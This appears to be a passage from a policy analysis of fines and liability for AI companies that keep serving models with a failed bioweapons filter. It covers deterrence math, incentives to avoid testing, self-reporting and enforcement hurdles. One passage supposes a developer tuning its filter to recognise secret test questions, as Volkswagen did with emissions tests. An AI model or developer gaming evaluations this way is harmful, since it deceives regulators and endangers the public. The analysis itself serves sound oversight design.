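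The company could instead have blocked only biology queries, which would have cost $1 million a day, so it gained just $40 million by continuing to answer them.

| Maximum fine under laws already passed | Chance of paying needed to deter, if the company must shut the model down | Chance needed if it must only block biology queries |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation) | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
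| $40 million (California, if each day counts) | Cannot deter | Only breaks even at 100% |
| $118 million (New York or Illinois, if each day counts) | Cannot deter | More than 34% |
| $1.2 billion (EU) | More than 50% | More than 3.3% |

A law that accepts the cheaper fix can therefore work with a fine one-fifteenth as large. But some dangers have no cheap fix. For example, someone planning an attack on a power grid may ask ordinary questions about many subjects, and a company might not be able to block those questions without blocking much else.

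The percentages also hold only if the company pays promptly. If it pays a $1.2 billion fine five years later and can earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine costs it about as much as paying $745 million today. The chance of paying would then have to be just over 80% to deter the company from leaving the whole model running.

Regulators' mistakes also weaken deterrence. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that fining innocent companies does as much damage as clearing guilty ones, because a company gains less by being careful if it may be fined anyway. Suppose a regulator investigates 80% of companies, guilty or not, and wrongly clears a fifth of the guilty ones it investigates. A company that leaves its model running then has a 64% chance of a $1.2 billion fine, an average cost of $768 million, which is enough to deter it. But if the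 regulator also wrongly fines a fifth of the innocent companies it investigates, a careful company has a 16% chance of a fine. Leaving the model running then adds only 48 percentage points to the risk, or $576 million to the average cost, and the company is better off leaving it running.

### Fines for defying an order

Once the government has ordered the company to suspend the model, the company is very unlikely to keep running it unnoticed, so the decision depends only on whether the daily fine exceeds the model's daily earnings. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine is $20 million a day, and the model earns $15 million. The government would therefore have to charge more than three quarters of the maximum to exceed those earnings, and under the U.S. House of Representatives text, good-faith efforts could reduce the fine.

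The July FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day is too small to make a company shut a model down completely, so the bill relies on the threat of prison to enforce a full shutdown. Either fine is large enough if the order only requires the company to block biology queries.

A daily fine with a fixed maximum also deters less as companies grow. If the model's earnings rose by half, to $22.5 million a day, even a $20 million daily fine would be less than the model earns. Congress could avoid this by setting the daily fine at, for example, twice the model's daily earnings.

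### Revenue and profit

The fixed fines look tiny compared with the largest AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

Despite its revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a $1.2 billion fine would have roughly tripled that loss.

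The gain in Becker's condition depends on how much worse off the company would be if it shut the model down, and neither figure measures that. Some of the company's costs would continue after a shutdown. Suppose the company in the invented case makes its $15 million a day after paying another $30 million a day for computers, under contracts it can't cancel. A shutdown would then cost it $45 million a day, and a daily fine of $20 million wouldn't deter it from running the model. Even a company that makes no profit can lose a great deal by shutting down a model, because it loses the revenue that was covering such costs.

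The EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue, so the maximum lags behind the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The EU's 3% maximum would be $168 million for a full year at that rate and about $2 billion for a full year at the 2026 rate.

### Setting the fine by the harm

Becker thought a fine should depend on the harm an offense does to others, not on the offender's income. He disagreed with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted fines to take a fixed share of the offender's fortune. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it will commit the offense only when it gains more than others lose. Some economists object to counting an offender's gains as a benefit, and many people would surely agree when the gains are profits from a model that helps terrorists.

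No attack had happened in the invented case, so a fine based on harm would have to reflect the risk of one. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The government could charge the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using it, whether or not it ruptures. The expected payment is $1 million either way, but the owner might not be able to afford $10 million.

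To calculate the equivalent for an AI model, the government needs a value for the lives at risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million per life, in 2025 prices. Such figures are based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

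Suppose that leaving the model running for 40 days creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack.

| Deaths if the attack succeeds | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $1.42 million |
| 10 million | 1,000 | $14.2 billion |

If the worst case is 1,000 deaths, a fine equal to the expected loss would be tiny compared with the company's $600 million gain. Even blocking biology queries would cost $40 million, more than the harm it prevented. With 10 million deaths, the expected loss is more than 20 times the company's gain. Blocking biology queries becomes worthwhile if an attack would kill more than about 28,000 people, and a full shutdown if it would kill more than about 423,000.

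History doesn't show which worst case to use. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, while the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions.

The dollar value assigned to a life affects the expected loss much less than the choice of worst case does. A notice from the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the Federal Register (2026) cites a median US estimate of about $7 million and an upper limit of roughly $16 million in federal guidance. Using the upper limit instead of the median slightly more than doubles the expected loss, while the choice of worst case changes it by a factor of 10,000. Estimates based on small everyday risks are also a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid losing 10 million people at once.

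### The chance of escaping punishment

A fine equal to the harm is too small if the company might never have to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell describe the standard correction, known as the multiplier: divide the harm by the probability of punishment. If the expected harm is $14.2 billion and the company has a 10% chance of paying, the fine should be $142 billion, which is more than three times the company's yearly revenue.

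The same reasoning applies to punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award such damages only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. This is a good reason to punish concealment more heavily than continued operation alone. If the company tells a regulator about the failed filter but leaves the model on, it might have a 90% chance of paying, and a fine of more than $667 million would outweigh its gain. If it hides the failure and has only a 20% chance of paying, the fine would have to be more than $3 billion.

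Richard Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that the multiplier is almost never necessary, because other remedies, often much smaller, can deter just as well. In the invented case, the law could require the company to block biology queries until it repaired the filter. With a 10% chance of punishment, a fine of just over $400 million would make the company comply, compared with $142 billion under the multiplier.

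Legislators could then use their estimate of the harm to decide whether the restriction is worth imposing, and use the company's gain to set the fine. They wouldn't have to agree on whether an attack would kill 30,000 people or 10 million, because blocking the queries makes sense in both cases. One weakness of this approach, which Polinsky and Shavell discuss for safety rules in general, is that a company that meets the required standard pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has no reason to release fewer risky models.

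### When the company can't pay

Weil proposes larger punitive awards in response to what economists call the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk or spend too little on safety.

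The richest AI companies would have the same problem in a large enough catastrophe. Suppose the company in the invented case has $100 billion in assets. At $14.2 million per life, an attack that killed 10 million people would do $142 trillion of harm, more than the world economy produces in a year. Lawsuits could take no more than the company's $100 billion, so with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, it would expect to lose only $10 million. Blocking biology queries would cost $40 million, so the company would save money by leaving them open, even if every victim's family were certain to win in court. A fine for leaving the queries open avoids this problem because the company can afford to pay it.

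Insurance is another possible remedy, but companies in this position have little reason to buy it. Shavell describes a person with $30,000 who could owe $100,000 after an accident. If they bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would cover losses they could not have paid anyway.

The government can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000, so they take more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

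Insurance can also make companies more careful if the insurer can check their precautions and charge careful customers less. Otherwise, it may make them more careless, because the insurer will pay for the damage. An insurer would therefore need access to an AI company's test results and filter logs. In the invented case, an insurer with that access could have threatened on day 0 to raise the premium or cancel the policy.

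No insurer could cover $142 trillion. Kierans and colleagues explain that the United States deals with a similar gap in nuclear power by limiting operators' liability to the insurance the industry can get. They note that this helps victims get paid quickly, but the cap doesn't make an accident any less harmful.

Shavell also considers requiring a minimum level of assets to take part in a dangerous activity. For AI, a minimum of several billion dollars would keep out developers with little to lose. It would also keep out small developers whose models do more good than harm, and leave the market to the largest companies.

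### Can a fine become a price?

A small fine can make behavior worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at 10 private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel. They counted late pickups for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers. Parents who were at least 10 minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, less than $3 at the time.

Late pickups at those six centers rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 during the 12 weeks of the fine. They stayed high for the four weeks after the researchers removed it. At the other four centers, which never had a fine, lateness fell slightly.

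Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the center would expel their child. Once there was a fine, they could infer that the worst consequence was losing 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have felt guilty about taking advantage of a teacher's kindness until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

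The first explanation could apply to AI companies. A company that discovers a dangerous capability today can't be sure whether it will face lawsuits, a criminal investigation or a sudden government order like the one Anthropic received in June. If regulators routinely fined companies $1 million and took no further action, executives might learn that they can afford to leave a dangerous model running. That is less likely if victims and prosecutors can still bring their own cases.

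The second explanation is harder to apply to a company, because its employees can feel guilty but the company itself can't. The daycare study doesn't test this, but it is plausible that a safety researcher who says it is wrong to leave the filter broken may have less influence once the finance department has budgeted for the fine.

The daycare fine was tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Their result is a good argument against token fines for AI companies, but weak evidence against fines that exceed what the company gains by keeping the model running.

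Becker was comfortable treating a fine as a price because he thought every punishment was one. The price of stealing a car, for example, might be six months in jail. He mentions a cartoon of a police car with a sign listing a $5 fine for every mile per hour over the limit and inviting drivers to choose a speed they can afford. But legislators who want to stop companies from knowingly helping people build weapons can show that they aren't selling permission by raising the fine for each repeat offense and letting a court order the company to stop.

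### Do fines change what companies do?

Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 study by Mark Cohen, which found that the penalties companies paid for crimes averaged 33% of the harm the crimes caused. Cohen didn't count compensation, civil penalties or private lawsuits, so the companies' total costs were higher. A fine smaller than the harm can also deter a company if it is larger than the company's gain, so the 33% figure doesn't show that the fines failed to deter.

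The evidence on how companies behave after a fine is mixed. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff reported in 2005 that in the early 1980s, injuries at US factories fell by about 19% after safety inspectors imposed a penalty, but that by the 1990s the effect had almost disappeared. In 2022 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy US attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of large corporate criminal settlements involved repeat offenders. That figure doesn't measure how many more companies would have reoffended if they hadn't been punished.

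A fine can also influence companies that didn't pay it. In a 2005 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, and that other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. The few leading frontier AI developers watch one another closely, so a large fine against one would probably get the others' attention. But inspectors check mills regularly, while an AI company hiding a dangerous test result may think nobody will find it.

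Damage to a company's reputation can cost more than a fine, depending on whom the company harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that companies that had misled investors lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. In an earlier study of environmental violations, whose victims are often strangers to the company, Karpoff and other colleagues found that the fall in share prices roughly matched the legal penalties. A broken bioweapons filter also mainly endangers strangers. Customers who use the model to write code may not leave over the broken filter, so more of the deterrence has to come from the fine.

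Employees might be less forgiving. A 2020 study by Matthew Johnson examined press releases in which the US workplace safety regulator named employers that had broken its rules. One press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 more inspections would have, apparently because employers feared how their workers would react. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, many of whom care about safety, so publicizing the violation along with the fine could make the penalty much more effective.

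## Does punishing knowledge make companies stop looking?

A large enough fine gives a company good reason to restrict a model it knows is dangerous. But if the fine applies only to companies that know about the danger, a company can also avoid it by never finding out. Any test might produce the evidence that makes the company liable. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to test less often, use tests that rarely find anything, or discuss bad results by phone rather than in writing.

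Patent law has led some companies to avoid learning about patents they might infringe. US courts can triple the damages when a company infringes a patent deliberately. In 2003, the law professor Mark Lemley and the lawyer Ragesh Tangri described companies responding by telling their engineers not to read other companies' patents.

### A company decides whether to test

Before day 0, nobody at the company in the invented case knows whether the bioweapons filter works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has failed, and a full $1 million test would certainly reveal a failure. The company would then block biology queries during the 40-day repair, at a cost of $40 million. It would also take two days to react, which would add $20 million in fines because the law charges $10 million for each day the company knowingly leaves the dangerous help available. Discovering a failure would therefore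 cost it $60 million.

If the company doesn't test, it won't know of a failure, so the government can't fine it. It could still lose its $100 billion in assets to lawsuits after an attack, but at the same 1 in 10,000 chance as before, an undiscovered failure costs it only $10 million on average.

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | $1 million + 10% × $60 million | $7 million |
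| Weak test costing $200,000 that finds one failure in five | $0.2 million + 10% × (20% × $60 million + 80% × $10 million) | $2.2 million |
| No test | 10% × $10 million | $1 million |

The company saves $6 million on average by not testing. If an attack would kill 10 million people, the full test would spare the public an expected loss of about $1.4 billion.

A higher fine gives companies even more reason to avoid testing. At $20 million a day, the full test would cost an average of $9 million, while not testing would still cost $1 million. The rule on willful blindness would not help either, because a 10% chance of failure is well short of the high probability it requires.

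### What economic models predict

Strict liability doesn't depend on what a company knew, so a company can't reduce its liability by staying ignorant. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that this rule gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks. Under negligence, that incentive depends on details such as whether a court considers only how careful the company was or also whether it should have found out more.

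*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) adds insurance to this analysis. A company that hasn't tested its product can buy insurance priced for the average risk. If it tests the product and finds it dangerous, it will face higher costs. A cautious company may therefore prefer to buy insurance and not test, even under strict liability. The case for strict liability also assumes that the company can pay for the harm, which no AI company could do after the worst attacks.

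A duty to disclose bad results can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares companies that must reveal what they learn with companies that may keep quiet. When disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or never tested, so a company loses less by finding a problem. It therefore tests more, and customers hear more good news about safe products. The paper shows that this can sometimes leave society better off.

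That is a weak argument for letting an AI company hide a broken bioweapons filter. In their model, the benefit comes from helping customers decide what to buy, but the victims of an attack may never have used the AI.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish measures that prevent wrongdoing, such as a locked cabinet, from measures that detect it, such as monitoring and internal investigations. They point out that detection discourages wrongdoing but also makes the company more likely to pay for whatever wrongdoing remains, even when liability doesn't depend on knowledge.

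Suppose monitoring reduces a company's violations from 10 to 8 a year, but raises the government's chance of learning about each one from 10% to 20%. With a fine of $10 million per violation, the company's expected fines rise from $10 million to $16 million a year. In the invented case, the safety memo could also raise expected fines, because it would help the government prove a violation even under a law that didn't require knowledge.

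Arlen and Kraakman recommend high penalties, with reductions for companies that monitor themselves, investigate problems and report them. A company that did all of this would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so it would have a reason to prevent violations. They focus mainly on deliberate misconduct by employees, but say the analysis also applies, with some changes, to unintentional wrongs.

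### Evidence from pollution control

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own air pollution, found much more than regulators had assumed, and told the state of Colorado. The state fined Coors about $1 million and later reduced the fine. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, describes how companies fined for problems they themselves had found began to demand protection. Several states then let companies keep the results of environmental audits out of court.

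The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a narrower policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. It can still take any profit the company made from the violation. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. A similar policy for AI might therefore exclude a broken bioweapons filter, the kind of problem the government most needs to hear about.

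Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor. Companies may have hidden the serious ones, but the policy's exclusions could also explain part of the difference.

Other studies are more encouraging. Sarah Stafford found in 2005 that the federal and state audit policies had improved compliance at hazardous waste facilities. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across US states from 1989 to 2003. Pollution tended to fall where states protected audit documents or gave companies limited immunity, but rose where the immunity was sweeping, because companies then had less reason to prevent it. Since the states chose their own laws, other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

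Leniency also seems to work best when companies expect inspections. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they reported. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the EPA's policy, concludes that self-policing can reduce inspection costs but not eliminate them, because the agency still needs a credible deterrent.

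### Evidence from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, but the country had no national system for warning other airlines' pilots. The United States set up a confidential reporting system in 1976, run by NASA because pilots didn't trust the regulator that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

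Denmark passed a similar law in 2001. Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year of the new system they filed more than 900. The law protected people who reported promptly, but also made it an offense not to report.

A rise in reports doesn't prove that flying became safer. Controllers also usually notice their own mistakes without paying for a test, so the Danish figures are better evidence that protection stops people from hiding what they know than that it makes them look for problems.

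### Would AI companies test anyway?

AI companies have other reasons to test their models. Drug companies want to know how well a model understands biology before they buy access, insurers may ask for test results, and a disaster would ruin a developer's reputation. In the example, the company saves $6 million by not testing, which is less than its revenue for an hour and a half. One large contract that depended on the test could be worth more than that. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, well before California could fine companies for violating their frameworks.

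These commercial motives are strongest for tests that help sell the product and weaker for open-ended searches for problems. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and that seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations also stayed off for about 11 months despite these motives.

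Companies also publish more about some risks than others. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged the risk of dangerous capabilities. The sample leaves out developers that weren't publicly traded at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

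Fear of liability could explain some of these gaps, but so could fear of bad publicity or a belief that the risks are remote. Neither study compares companies facing more liability with companies facing less, so neither can show whether liability changes what AI companies test or publish.

### Compulsory and independent tests

If the law required the full test, a company could stay ignorant only by breaking the law. Its silence would also be easier to interpret, because failing to report a test would be a violation. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose wouldn't reduce testing if the government could perfectly control how companies gather information.

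Regulators have limited knowledge, and the tests they require can be narrow. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame but not how toxic the smoke is.

An AI company could pass a required test that covers only well-known pathogens and never check the others. It could also tune its filter to recognize the test questions, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Regulators could make this harder by changing the questions often and keeping them secret.

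Outside testers have less reason to protect the company, unless they depend on it for work. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

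This is strong evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own reviewers, as they could under some of the federal proposals. A developer could still hinder a tester it hadn't chosen by providing an old version of the model, limiting the number of queries or answering questions slowly.

### Fines for not testing

A fine for skipping a required test can be much smaller than a fine for running a dangerous model. If the government is certain to notice a skipped test, a fine of just over $6 million makes running the full test cheaper than skipping it. If the chance of noticing is 50%, the fine would have to be more than $12 million.

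In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) suggest making the fine for a violation depend on how hard the company looked for problems. A company that had tested thoroughly would pay less for the same broken filter than one that hadn't.

Companies could respond by running tests that look thorough but rarely find anything. In the example, the weak test costs the company $4.8 million less than the full one, and a regulator who only counts tests would treat them as equal. An inspector could check a test by planting a known fault in a copy of the system and seeing whether the test detects it.

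### Treating ignorance as knowledge

Under a constructive knowledge standard, the government could fine the company for what a reasonable test would have revealed. If the filter had been broken for 40 days, the fine would be $400 million. If there is a 10% chance that the filter has failed, the full test is the cheaper choice when the government has more than a 15% chance of discovering a failure the company didn't test for.

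A company that never tested its model may be hard to catch, because it has no memo for an investigator or whistleblower to find. It could also stop keeping the logs that would show when its filter failed, so the law would have to require companies to keep those logs.

Developers might also keep the standard low together, since courts judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum standard.

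### Lower fines for companies that report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a lower fine can persuade offenders to come forward. Suppose the full fine is $500 million and an offender has a 20% chance of paying it. Staying silent costs $100 million on average, so the offender will report the offense if doing so reduces the fine to $100 million or slightly less. The penalty deters the offense about as well as before, and the government spends less on investigations.

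But in this model, offenders already know what they did. A company that hasn't tested its filter must first decide whether to test it. If only knowing violations carry a fine, the company pays nothing if it stays ignorant and $100 million if it finds and reports a violation. The lower fine would encourage a company to report a known danger but could still discourage it from looking for one.

A company could also abuse the discount by reporting only trivial faults, or by waiting to report a serious one until an inspector seemed likely to find it. The government could refuse the discount once an inspector or employee had raised the problem. US antitrust law does something similar by giving full immunity only to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, so each member worries that another will confess first. A single AI developer has no such partners, but its employees could create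 the same pressure if the government rewarded them for reporting faults.

### Time to fix the fault

A grace period would let a company avoid a fine if it acted quickly after discovering a danger. In the example, a two-day grace period would remove the $20 million fine and cut the average cost of the full test from $7 million to $5 million. But the company would still save $4 million by not testing, because discovering a failure would force it to block biology queries.

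A company could delay the start of the grace period by calling a result "preliminary" for weeks. The law could instead start the period when any employee responsible for safety reasonably believes that the filter has failed.

The period should also be short. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 allowed 30 days for minor first violations, but that much time would let the company keep answering biology queries for most of the repair. Two days would be ample time to block those queries, and the company could take longer to finish the repair as long as the queries stayed blocked.

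With a two-day grace period, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough to deter a company from skipping the test, if the government were certain to notice.

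## Why are these penalties hard to enforce?

To fine the company in the invented case, the government would have to learn about the failed filter, prove how dangerous the failure was, defend the fine in court and collect the money. The first step may be the hardest, because the memo, the test results and the filter logs are on the company's computers.

### Finding the evidence

The main US office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, whose official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total, including a loan from a government technology fund, at about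 $15 million, which the company in the invented case earns in a day.

The center also lacks power. As Transformer points out, no developer or federal official has to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 withdrawal but had little effect on the decision. The administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that month, and by November it had no permanent director. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million but would mostly let it continue its current work.

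The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 140 staff by mid-2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that oversee compliance and the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. That may still be too few, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

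Until August 2026, the office depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* explains. The Commission can now demand documents and access, and fine a company just for refusing to answer, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It soon sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

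The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". Talks suit a company that wants help fixing a problem, but the company in the invented case is hiding one. The Commission would do better to ask it a precise question in writing, such as whether any bioweapons safeguard had failed in the past 90 days. The company would then have to admit the failure or risk a fine for a false answer.

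The best way to deal with secrecy is probably to put inspectors inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act would. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and covers most of its budget with fees from the industry. Similar fees could pay for AI inspectors.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Federal inspectors had been on site for years, but the plant's operator had given the regulator misleading information. The operator later paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case.

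### Proving the danger without spreading it

Once the government has the memo, it may still have to show that the model gave an attacker meaningful help. The most persuasive evidence would be the model's answers, but publishing them would give the same help to anyone who read them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that experts have not agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with weapons, and that the government lacks a workable way to use classified intelligence in such tests.

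Most of the evidence in these cases would be dangerous to publish but not classified, so a judge could seal it. US courts presume that the public may see court records, and judges usually prefer to black out particular passages rather than seal whole documents. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge suits allowed weapons instructions to be blacked out. A judge can also limit the most sensitive material to lawyers and approved experts.

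Classified evidence needs stricter handling. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out the steps:

1. The defendant tells the court which secrets it expects to reveal.
2. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether the defense can use them.
3. The government can offer a summary or admit the relevant facts instead. The judge accepts this if the defendant can still make substantially the same defense.
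4. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still won't release the secret, the judge can dismiss the charge.

The procedure has helped prosecutors win convictions in cases involving classified information, including that of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer found guilty in 2015 of leaking to a journalist. It can also end a prosecution, as it did in 1989, when a judge dismissed charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief accused of lying to investigators, because the attorney general refused to release classified material Fernandez needed for his defense.

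The act doesn't apply to civil cases, and most of the AI laws and bills rely on civil fines. The government can withhold state secrets in a civil case, but it may then lose its own claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft and wanted $1.35 billion back from the manufacturers. Their defense depended on secret technology, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood financially, and the Navy couldn't recover the money. That ruling concerned a contract, but an AI company that needed classified evidence to defend itself would surely cite it.

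Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by fining conduct that is easier to prove. The government could use dates and logs to show that a company ignored an order, left a required filter off or missed a reporting deadline, without showing a jury how to make a weapon. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they announce that a plant has broken security rules but withhold the details.

### Who may impose the fine?

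The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission used an in-house process to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled traditional fraud claims.

The Court upheld a different arrangement, by eight votes to one, in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Court allowed this because neither company had to pay until the Justice Department sued and proved the case anew to a jury. In the meantime, the fines accrued no interest and the FCC couldn't use the unpaid orders against the companies.

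Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could, after a hearing, impose fines of up to $20 million a day. The U.S. House text does not provide for a jury in imposing them, and its section on court review covers shutdown orders but not fines.

| Question | SEC fine in *Jarkesy* | FCC fines in *AT&T* | Homeland Security fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency collect without suing? | Yes | No | The bill doesn't specify |
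| Is there a jury before the company must pay? | No | Yes, if the company refuses to pay | The bill doesn't provide one |
| Is it constitutional? | No | Yes | Doubtful |

The department could argue that it doesn't need a jury. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. *Jarkesy* left that decision standing because those rules resembled a "detailed building code", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy*. A duty to keep a working off switch also looks like part of a building code. The argument is weaker for a fine that depends on whether an AI system killed 10 people, because that case resembles an ordinary negligence suit. A federal appeals court compared the FCC's claim against AT&T to negligence, but the Supreme Court later upheld the fine on other grounds, according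 to The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026).

The Kill Switch Act also lets the department ask the US attorney general to sue for "appropriate relief". If that relief includes the fine, a jury could hear the case, which would resolve most of the constitutional problem. Congress could remove the doubt by making the fine collectible only through a new trial, as it did for the FCC. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) cites a court brief that identifies similar procedures in at least 11 other federal laws.

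The FCC's procedure is lawful, but it can be slow and may produce little money. The Justice Department has five years to sue and can decide not to. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in fines for illegal robocalls since 2015, of which the government had collected $6,790. A large AI company is much easier to find than a robocaller, but it could still delay payment for years. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could speed up enforcement by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits. The state AI laws already rely on attorneys general to sue, as do the July FRONTIER Act's fines for breaking a safety framework.

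The Supreme Court may limit agencies further. In April 2026 it agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC*, a case about whether the Constitution stops the department from deciding for itself that a farm owes money over its treatment of workers. The jury cases concern money, so none of them would prevent a quick shutdown order.

### Excessive fines, vague rules and free speech

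The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the Supreme Court ruled that taking it all would be grossly out of proportion to the offense, since the money was legal and he had only failed to report it.

The U.S. Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines protects companies. Colorado's supreme court held in 2019 that it does, in the case of a motel company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for having no workers' compensation insurance. It also held that courts should consider each day's fine separately when deciding whether the fines are excessive.

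That approach would help the government defend a fine of $10 million a day against a company earning $15 million a day from a dangerous model. The $716 million fine the invented company could owe under the AI Incident Reporting Act would be harder to defend, because nobody was hurt and the company repaired the filter after 40 days. The government could answer that the fine was only $2 million for each day the company failed to report a weapons risk. A fine of $142 billion, based on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, would be the easiest to challenge.

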